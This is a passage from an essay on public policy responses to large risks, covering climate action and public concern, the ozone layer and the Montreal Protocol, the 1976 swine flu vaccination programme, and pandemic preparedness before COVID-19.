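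The economist Martin Weitzman replied that uncertainty is a reason to do more. A small probability of catastrophic warming can outweigh everything else in the calculation, just as fire insurance is worth buying for a house that will probably never burn. The case for waiting for better technology is also incomplete, because the countries that waited for cheaper solar panels relied on others to buy them early. Panels became cheap largely because Germany, and later China, paid for them when they were expensive, and manufacturers learned by making more of them.

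A simpler problem with using Nordhaus to defend governments' record is that his policy ramp started with an immediate carbon tax, low at first and rising every year, which most governments did not introduce. His argument supports less action than campaigners wanted in the 1990s, but much more than the United States took.

### Concern and salience

The largest survey on the subject suggests that a lack of public support is not what keeps governments from doing more about climate change. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries through the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. They found that 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. When asked how many others in their country would give the 1 per cent, respondents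 guessed 43 per cent on average, and they underestimated the figure in every country.

The underestimate could hold back policy, because people tend to contribute to a common effort when they think others will, and politicians who make the same mistake will expect more resistance than exists. But saying yes to an interviewer costs nothing, and people may object when they actually have to pay. The French protests were about a few cents on a litre of fuel. Willingness was also lower in rich countries, which have emitted the most, and in the United States just under half of respondents said they were willing.

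Climate change ranks much lower when surveys make people choose between issues. Early in 2024 the Pew Research Center asked Americans which of twenty issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The economy was chosen by 73 per cent and climate change by 36 per cent, which put it close to the bottom. Among Republicans, 12 per cent chose climate change. Gallup asks an open question about the country's most important problem, and in 2025 only around 2 per cent named anything to do with the environment, even though a record 48 per cent had told Gallup in March of that year that warming would pose a serious threat to them in their lifetimes.

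Politicians who want votes respond mostly to the problems people name first, because a voter who worries about warming but chooses a candidate based on food prices gives them little reason to act on warming.

### Does extreme weather change minds?

After 1988, many people expected that worse weather would eventually close this gap. Evidence so far suggests that it helps a little in some places. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) compared how Californian neighbourhoods voted on environmental measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 km of a recent wildfire, but almost entirely in Democratic areas. Roman Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that unusual heat and dry spells in Europe raised environmental concern and votes for Green parties, with smaller effects in poorer regions. Brulle and his colleagues found no measurable effect of extreme weather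 on national concern in the United States.

A survey by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) of more than 70,000 people in 68 countries may explain the difference. Living through extreme weather mostly did not predict support for climate policy, but attributing that weather to climate change did. People tend to explain events such as floods by what they already believe.

climatexai, in *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career on climate campaigns, comes to a similar view from experience. It lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the Pakistan floods of 2022 and the European heatwaves of summer 2026, and sees no change after any of them in proportion to the problem. The writer blames the lack of a movement strong enough to keep up the pressure once the news moved on. This is one campaigner's opinion, though it agrees with what Birkland says about attention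 that does not turn into law.

### The position in 2026

The world emitted about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025, two-thirds more than in 1990, according to the Global Carbon Project. In 2024 the world had its first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to hold the long-term average to that level. Each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement and renews it every five years. This avoids the dispute that turned the US Senate against the Kyoto Protocol, but nobody can enforce the targets. In 2025 China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. The European Union agreed on a 90 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2040, part of which countries may meet by paying for cuts abroad.

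The United States, by contrast, has been undoing its climate policies. In July 2025 Congress cut short most of the 2022 subsidies for wind, solar and electric cars. In January 2026 the country left the Paris Agreement for the second time, and President Donald Trump ordered it to withdraw from the IPCC and the 1992 convention. In February the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for most federal limits on them.

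Yet the outlook for warming is better than it was when governments met in Paris. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, and battery prices fell by a similar amount. China makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. The European Union has made large companies pay for their emissions since 2005, so some governments have reached the fourth level of response and stayed there.

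The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, or 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries kept all their promises. At the time of the Paris conference, expected warming was 3°C to 3.5°C. Part of the latest improvement comes from changes in method, and the agency calculated that the American withdrawal from Paris would cancel about 0.1°C of it.

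## The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable group of chemicals. Nobody could yet identify a person whom CFCs had harmed. Less than three years later, governments agreed to phase them out. They had been far slower to limit carbon dioxide, even though American officials had received a warning about it nine years before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer.

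### Molina and Rowland's theory

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that hardly burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators from the 1930s, later in air conditioners and foam, and above all in spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after they escape:

1. Near the ground CFCs react with almost nothing, so they last for decades and slowly drift upwards.
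2. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a loose oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). It is now free to start again, and can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.
4. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so with less of it more of that light reaches the ground.

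Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an estimate that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Because CFCs last so long, a government that waited for measurable harm would face decades more of damage even after a complete ban.

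### The aerosol ban and the lull

In the mid-1970s the United States used almost half the world's CFCs. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was "purely speculative". But American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in non-essential spray cans, and American production of such cans fell by nearly 95 per cent. The ban cost little because other propellants and pump sprays were already on sale.

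The European Community did much less. Its industry warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, and most of its governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the biggest producers.

Interest then fell in the United States too. Spray cans had been the easiest use of CFCs to eliminate, and many people thought the ban had solved the problem. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer continued emissions would eventually destroy, from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. President Ronald Reagan's government was sceptical of new regulation. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said that the United States would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if it had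 known then what it knew in 1982.

A year later the United States changed course and proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, which would have cost it nothing more. The Europeans proposed a cap on production capacity, and their companies had plenty of unused capacity. Neither side would accept the other's plan.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits on CFCs. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) describes it as a framework for cooperation in research, observation and scientific assessment. But governments also agreed in Vienna to keep negotiating, aiming for a binding protocol by 1987.

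### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Satellites showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 300 is typical outside the polar regions. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest Antarctic reading fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985.

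No model had predicted anything like this. Some chemists suspected chlorine from CFCs. Other scientists thought that winds were bringing up ozone-poor air from below, or that the solar cycle was responsible.

The dates make it hard to accept the now common belief that the ozone hole led governments to sign the treaty. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared past disasters for their relevance to AI, calls the hole's discovery a warning shot that created public and political urgency, but adds that the groundwork was already in place.

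| Date | What happened | What was known about the hole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, and the plan for a protocol by 1987 | Not yet published |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues' paper | Large loss, cause unknown |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports international limits | Cause disputed |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Cause disputed |
| March 1988 | An expert panel reports, and DuPont promises to stop making CFCs | CFCs the main cause |
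| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC use | CFCs the main cause |

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators set the hole aside because nobody could explain it. They relied instead on the original theory and on a large international assessment of 1986, which concluded that growing CFC use would eventually destroy much of the ozone layer. While they met in Montreal, NASA was flying instruments into the hole from southern Chile. Their measurements showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's reactions, rose. NASA announced this on 30 September, two weeks after the signing. The treaty's terms also support Benedick's account, since a 50 per cent cut by 1998 would have been a strangely mild response if governments had been sure that CFCs were already destroying half the ozone over a continent.

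However, a study of British policy quoted by Sunstein found that the discovery of the ozone hole "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations". The hole gave people something to picture, and DuPont came to support international limits only after it was discovered. The discovery must also have made the Academy's reassuring estimate of 2 to 4 per cent harder to trust, since the models behind that estimate had missed an enormous loss. Benedick's account is also weakened by the fact that diplomats, and the ministers who instruct them, can worry about something they leave out of the official argument.

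The ozone hole probably helped the governments that wanted real cuts in the Montreal negotiations against those that would have settled for a freeze, but nobody can say by how much. It did not start the negotiations or supply their scientific case. Its effect is much clearer after March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, blamed CFCs for the hole. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. (Sunstein lists the panel among the influences on the Montreal negotiations, but it reported six months after they ended.)

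### Why governments could agree

The threat of skin cancer made ozone loss a personal danger. Sunstein argues that skin cancer was easy to imagine, that people connected it with pleasures such as sunbathing, and that the loss of a "protective shield" was vivid. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, Reagan's Interior Secretary, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty. He complained that they had misrepresented him, but the ridicule that followed damaged the opponents of controls. Fear of cancer can't fully explain the American response, though, because Europeans get skin cancer too, and their governments accused the Americans of "scare-mongering".

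The structure and interests of the CFC industry explain more of the difference. A few dozen chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments could control the supply without regulating everyone who owned a refrigerator. CFCs were only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales. The company had already lost its easiest market to the aerosol ban, and an environmental group had sued the EPA to make it regulate the remaining uses. There was therefore a real possibility that DuPont would face strict rules at home while ICI, its British competitor, faced none. DuPont warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries outside the treaty.

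DuPont's motives remain uncertain. Sunstein thinks concern for its reputation and the prospect of selling new products both played a part. DuPont had largely stopped work on substitutes around 1980, although some European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed them, and The Option Space implies that profitable ones already existed. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation guaranteed a market, since they would cost more than CFCs. So substitutes were achievable, but companies finished developing them because of the treaty.

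The EPA wanted strong controls, but the White House budget office opposed them. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for a freeze on the chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually their virtual elimination. Benedick recalled that a study by the president's economic advisers ended the deadlock. It found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even using industry's estimate of the cost.

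The Europeans gave way too. West Germany wanted stronger measures than Britain and France did, and in January 1987 Belgium replaced Britain as chair of the Community's discussions, followed by Denmark.

### A treaty built to be tightened

Under the protocol, industrial countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. They would also freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Three other provisions gave governments reasons to join and made it easier to strengthen the controls later.

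Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products containing CFCs, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. Poorer countries that used very little CFC per person had ten more years to comply. Members had to review the science at least every four years. If they could not agree on deeper cuts in a chemical already on the list, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could impose the cuts on all members without ratification by national parliaments.

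The members used this procedure in London in June 1990. They agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and added other chemicals to the treaty. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996.

The London meeting also dealt with China and India, which had stayed out of the treaty. Both used few CFCs but expected their people to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators, and they did not see why damage done to the atmosphere by rich countries should make those refrigerators more expensive. The new Multilateral Fund would pay the extra cost of switching. It started with $160 million for three years, or up to $240 million if both countries joined, which they soon did. The United States opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting. The Option Space includes the fund among the tools that were ready when the ozone hole appeared, but the fund was created three years after the treaty,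 so it explains only why nearly every country joined.

### Sunstein's comparison with Kyoto

Sunstein argues that the United States led the way on ozone and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate because of the costs and benefits to itself. His figures for the ozone treaty come from a 1988 EPA analysis, and those for Kyoto come from a model by Nordhaus and fellow economist Joseph Boyer.

| For the United States, in billions of dollars | Montreal | Kyoto |
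| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,352 | −325 |

Most of the benefit of ozone controls comes from preventing skin cancer deaths over nearly two centuries. The EPA expected more than five million extra deaths by 2165 without controls. It valued each life at about $3 million and discounted future benefits at 2 per cent a year. The figures in the Kyoto column are based on the assumptions that rich countries keep to their Kyoto limits indefinitely, that developing countries never accept any, and that the discount rate is close to market returns.

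The bottom row matters most for the theory. Countries usually have a reason to free ride on a problem like this, but on these figures the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The figures also suggest why the talks did not have to wait for scientists to explain the ozone hole. With benefits 170 times the costs, controls were worth having even if there was only a 1 per cent chance that Molina and Rowland were right.

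The two columns are not really comparable, because they use different discount rates. Raising the rate for Montreal from 2 to 6 per cent might shrink the ozone benefit by a factor of about 50, to around $70 billion. That would still be more than three times the cost, so the ozone treaty would still be worthwhile. The result for Kyoto depends more on the assumptions behind it, and critics have argued that models like Nordhaus's leave out much of the damage from warming. Sunstein says he does not endorse any particular set of figures, and that his point is about what officials believed at the time.

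Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that the comparison understates the differences between ozone depletion and climate change. Far more activities cause climate change, and dealing with it takes much broader measures. That is true, but these differences are also a large part of why Kyoto looked so expensive. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, agree with Sunstein that a worldwide scheme using economic incentives would make emissions cuts cheaper, but doubt that it would much change which countries benefit.

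Sunstein's theory explains Britain less well. British people needed the ozone layer as much as Americans did, but their government resisted controls for a decade, and the best explanation is its closeness to ICI. The theory treats a government as if it weighed costs and benefits for the whole country. That assumption fits the United States in 1987 partly because the largest American producer had stopped opposing controls.

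Sunstein also leaves aside the possibility that Kyoto would have led to something broader. A treaty's first targets can be a poor guide to its value. The cuts first agreed in Montreal were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere, but the treaty succeeded because its members kept tightening it.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Multilateral Fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Much of its work now concerns hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs. They don't harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added them to the Montreal Protocol, a change that could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

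The size of the hole still varies a lot with the weather. The UN's weather agency reports in its September bulletin (WMO, 2026) that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a peak ozone deficit more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole kept the air cold, and the hole became the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, a long-time leader of NASA's ozone research, said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

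WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the UN's 2022 assessment projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) schedules the next full assessment for release at the end of 2026.

Those dates may be too optimistic because of an exemption in the treaty. It does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, since negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, challenge that assumption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives their figures: this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, about 3.6 per cent now escapes,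 and at current rates the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to 2073. (That date is so much later than 2040 apparently because the study tracks chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, which take longer than ozone to return to 1980 levels.)

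## The swine flu vaccination programme of 1976

The governments that limited CFCs acted before they could prove harm, and the harm turned out to be real. In March 1976 President Gerald Ford acted just as early against a new flu virus, which then disappeared. His government vaccinated more than 40 million people in eleven weeks, and stopped when the vaccine seemed to be paralysing a few recipients. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decision from files and interviews. Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the next administration, commissioned it. He already thought poorly of the programme, but he wanted lessons rather than culprits, and most of the people involved agreed to talk.

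### Thirteen cases

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, began to fall ill. Most had that winter's ordinary flu. One soldier refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in him and three others. The army eventually confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives a figure of more than 200. Nobody found the virus spreading anywhere else in the world.

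The CDC had good reasons to worry. The virus had passed between people, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Scientists also believed that a swine virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. No laboratory test could show whether the new virus was as deadly.

Specialists also expected a pandemic soon because they thought one came about every eleven years. This was much weaker evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review that found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics.

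### From "possible" to "will"

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within about two weeks to have enough doses by winter. Everyone at the meeting agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most members privately put the chance at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a number aloud. They told Neustadt and Fineberg these figures only after no pandemic had occurred, so their estimates at the time may have been higher. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of injecting it, but got no answer, according to a New York Times reporter who was there.

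David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a nine-page memo for his superiors. It called a pandemic a "strong possibility", mentioned the 1918 pandemic, and described the choice as "go or no go". It listed four options, but Sencer had written three of them to be rejected. Under the fourth, the government would spend $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine, and aim to immunise 213 million people in three months.

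The memo was finished on 13 March. Two days later David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He was presenting as certain a risk that most of the advisers who had met five days earlier thought unlikely, and few of them had expected the virus to be severe.

Ford's aides saw that he could hardly refuse. He was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, and if he did refuse and the memo leaked, he would seem to have risked lives to save money. One aide called it "a gun to our head". Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a risk of 2 or 5 per cent had been too small to spend money on. Others warned Ford that people would be unhappy with him whether or not a pandemic came. If none came, they would have sore arms in October, just before the election,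 and if one did, they would say he had done too little.

Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that Ford was trying to protect public health, not to win votes. He asked to hear a range of scientific opinion, and on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. Alexander was absent because nobody had put him on the list. Everyone supported the programme in a show of hands, and nobody spoke when Ford asked for objections. Most of the people Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed had assumed that he had already decided.

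Ford went straight to the press room and announced that he was asking Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". Congress approved the money within about three weeks. Several of the programme's supporters had been looking for a chance to show the country the value of preventive medicine, so they fit Kingdon's idea of policy entrepreneurs fairly well.

The plan that Ford approved combined two decisions, to make the vaccine and to inject it. The deadline for eggs applied only to the first, and the second could have waited at least until doses were ready. Ford's budget officials saw no reason to make him decide twice. He also had no estimate of a pandemic's probability that he could revise. In July he asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still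 unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that an "unknown" probability can't fall, even though most specialists thought the odds were falling every week.

### A summer without swine flu

In June, the field trials showed that one type of vaccine gave many children a fever or a sore arm, and that a single dose of the other type did not protect them. Children would need two doses, but the manufacturers had planned for one. This left out children, the group that had spread the disease most in earlier pandemics.

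Sabin now changed his mind. He wanted to store the vaccine and train local volunteers, who could immunise a neighbourhood in a day or two if the virus came back. The CDC replied that a pandemic virus could spread across the country in less than two months, that most vaccination programmes would take two to three months, and that each injection needed two weeks to work. Most of the advisers sided with the CDC. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have finished vaccinating in six to eight weeks.

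Three days after that meeting, the insurance industry told the government that it would not cover the manufacturers. In 1974 a federal court had upheld a $200,000 award against a vaccine company for a child's polio, despite expert testimony that the vaccine had not caused it. Insurers worried more about the cost of fighting baseless claims from 200 million injections than about such awards. The manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine without insurance.

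Congress did not want to help drug and insurance companies when nobody had caught swine flu for months. Then, at the start of August, a mysterious lung disease struck people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. It killed 34 people, according to Christopher Klein, writing for History.com. Swine flu was considered a possible cause for four days, until the CDC ruled it out on 5 August. By then the outbreak had given enough momentum to a bill that made the federal government the defendant in any claim over the vaccine, and Ford signed it a week later. An outbreak of a different disease had been the focusing event that saved the programme.

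### Guillain-Barré syndrome

Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after getting injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. The CDC explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some would inevitably die just after a flu shot. Explaining this before vaccination began would have been better. Ford got his injection on television, and most of the suspensions soon ended.

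By mid-December the programme had reached twice as many people as any earlier flu campaign. Some small states had vaccinated 80 per cent of adults, and others no more than 10 per cent.

In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. The CDC showed little interest in a single case, but within about a week it had heard of several more from three states. Its staff surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found signs that vaccinated people were at higher risk. Officials did not yet know how large the risk was, so they could not describe it on a consent form, and there was still no epidemic to justify the risk. They suspended the programme on 16 December.

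The CDC's data in January 1977 suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome eleven times as likely. The risk of developing it was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million. For 40 million vaccinated people, that implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. A later review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, gives nearly the same risk, one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

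Studies of later flu vaccines have found a smaller risk or none:

- *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* found that the syndrome was about twice as common in the six weeks after vaccination, in data from seven European countries.
- *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* estimated two to five extra cases per million vaccinations in Italy. The link with flu-like illness and other respiratory infections was much stronger than the link with the vaccine.
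- *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* reports that most estimates are consistent with chance, including a study of the 2010 to 2014 flu seasons that found no increase.

These results are reassuring about modern vaccines. They don't show that the 1976 finding was a mistake, because they concern different vaccines.

### Making the vaccine and waiting

Alexander's question can be answered with rough numbers. Suppose a pandemic would kill 60,000 Americans, about as many as the Asian flu of 1957. Vaccinating 100 million people beforehand would save 30,000 of them, while storing the vaccine until a second outbreak would save only 15,000.

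Making the vaccine is then an easy decision. Even at a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, a stockpile would save an expected 300 lives for $100 million, or about $330,000 each. This is far below the $3 million per life that the EPA later used for the ozone layer.

The decision to inject the vaccine is harder to judge. At the 1976 rate, 100 million injections would cause about 50 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome. In March, waiting for a second outbreak seemed likely to lead to far more expected deaths, from 300 if the risk of a pandemic was 2 per cent to 3,000 if it was 20 per cent. But nobody could get an injection until October, and by then the southern hemisphere had been through its winter. Suppose a virus capable of causing a pandemic had a 90 per cent chance of turning up somewhere by then. If none did, a 10 per cent risk of a pandemic would fall to about 1 per cent.

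| Chance of a pandemic, judged in March | Chance in October, after no new cases | Expected deaths from waiting, if delay costs 15,000 lives | The same, if delay costs 5,000 lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.2% | 30 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 165 | 55 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 365 | 120 |

Waiting is better wherever expected deaths are below 50. The last column assumes the sceptical states were right about how fast they could work. A sensible plan in March would therefore have been to make the vaccine, prepare the clinics, and start injections only if the virus spread between people somewhere else or the October estimate was still above an agreed level.

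Sencer may still have been right, because a pandemic as bad as 1918 would make waiting about eight times as harmful. But the table leaves out about 950 cases of paralysis, and nobody knew the Guillain-Barré risk in October, because trials on a few thousand volunteers could not have revealed it. The choice was close, and it depended on how quickly the states could vaccinate and how much a quiet summer should reassure people. By combining the two decisions, Ford's government applied the odds as they stood in March to a decision it did not have to make until October.

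### A reasonable bet or a bad process?

Ford defended the programme by saying he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution". Sencer and Millar, who ran it, argue that if the virus had spread, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. That is surely true, and a government that prepares enough for pandemics will sometimes prepare for one that never arrives.

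Neustadt and Fineberg accept that vaccine manufacturing could begin at the first hint of a killer virus, but they call it a mistake to take all-out action without an evident danger. Other governments' choices support this view. Britain had the same evidence and chose only a programme for high-risk groups and a small stockpile. Canada's advisers recommended flu shots for about half the population, leaving out healthy children and most adults between 40 and 65.

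Buying the vaccine was a reasonable bet, but the process was flawed because the government went on to mass injections without a point at which anyone had to reconsider. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended setting such points in advance when the scientific evidence is thin.

### The cost of a false alarm

Ford lost the election in November, but swine flu had hardly been an issue in the campaign. The officials and the CDC suffered more. Califano's team decided to replace Sencer, partly because of swine flu and partly because he had run the agency for more than ten years. The news leaked during a televised meeting on flu vaccine in February 1977, and many people thought Califano had dismissed him on the spot. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted,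 and had now lost that trust.

Before the March meeting, CDC staff had told one another that they would be blamed for a pandemic whatever they did, and accused of raising a false alarm if none came. One of Sencer's colleagues had warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. In March 1976, such deaths seemed a greater danger to a career than a false alarm.

The government was more cautious the next time. In early 1978 a new strain, the Russian flu, reached the United States and, unlike the swine flu, spread. Califano asked for $15 million to help states vaccinate people at high risk, about a ninth of what Ford had requested. Some members of a Senate subcommittee still scoffed at a plan from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". But the Russian flu closely resembled a mild virus from the 1950s, so a smaller programme made sense anyway.

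The effect on the public is less clear. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* repeats a claim that the programme set off an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on most people was small, but said nobody had good information about it.

Officials remembered the 1976 programme. The Hedgehog Review (2020) recalls it as a case study in the core curriculum of Harvard's Kennedy School, which trains future officials. When another swine flu appeared in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) used the programme as a warning against both neglect and overreaction. Health agencies watched more closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome that year but still vaccinated on a large scale, so the memory of 1976 seems to have changed how they ran a programme more than whether they started one. It is harder still to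 show that this memory slowed anyone down in early 2020.

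## The first weeks of COVID-19

In 1976, six weeks after a laboratory identified swine flu in four soldiers, the American government decided to vaccinate the whole country. Early in 2020, officials in London and Washington had much stronger evidence about a new coronavirus but moved more slowly. The Independent reports that Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, later told MPs that on 31 January ministers had approved a planning assumption of 820,000 deaths. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, first chaired an emergency meeting about the virus on 2 March and told people to stay at home on 23 March. Taiwan had been inspecting passengers from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, since 31 December.

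### Plans and exercises

The British government publishes a register of the emergencies it considers most serious. In the 2017 edition, officials ranked pandemic influenza highest for impact, estimating that it would kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. They expected an outbreak of any other new disease to kill up to 100 people.

The main plan was an influenza strategy from 2011. Flu spreads quickly, often before people know they are ill, so the planners doubted they could stop it. They meant to treat the sick, keep essential services running and vaccinate people once a vaccine was ready. They had no comparable plan for suppressing a disease for months by testing people and isolating their contacts.

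In October 2016, ministers, officials and local services rehearsed a flu pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. The exercise covered the later stages of a pandemic, according to a briefing released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), so participants practised coping with overloaded hospitals rather than deciding whether to slow the spread. The UK government's report on the exercise, *Annex B*, judged the command structures sound but the country's plans and capacity "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. A month later, Sally Davies, the chief medical officer, told a conference in Doha that Britain "could not cope with the excess bodies", according to the New Statesman. The public did not see the full report until someone leaked it in 2020.

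According to the UK government's *Annex A*, ministers accepted and acted on all 22 of the exercise's recommendations. But by June 2020 officials had marked only eight as complete. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic work. In February 2016, health officials had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and had asked for a plan for quarantining contacts. That scenario was much closer to what happened in 2020, but the government did not publish the report on the rehearsal until 2021.

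The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists brought a new flu home from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Federal agencies argued about who was in charge, states could not get clear answers about supplies, and the country could not make enough masks or medicines for itself. Officials wrote up these problems in a draft report in October 2019, about three months before the first American case of COVID-19.

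### The Global Health Security Index

That same October, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published an index of how well 195 countries could handle an epidemic. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second, with 77.9. South Korea was ninth and New Zealand 35th, and the index did not cover Taiwan. At a press conference on 26 February 2020, President Donald Trump held up the ranking as evidence that the country was ready.

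The researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country. The questions covered prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international rules and general risks such as political instability. Britain ranked first in the world for rapid response. Many of the questions were about whether a country had a law, a laboratory network or a plan, and few could show whether the country's leaders would use the plan in time.

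Averaging also hid weaknesses. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first overall, even though it ranked 175th for access to healthcare and received the lowest possible mark for public confidence in government. The index did state that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only about 40 out of 100.

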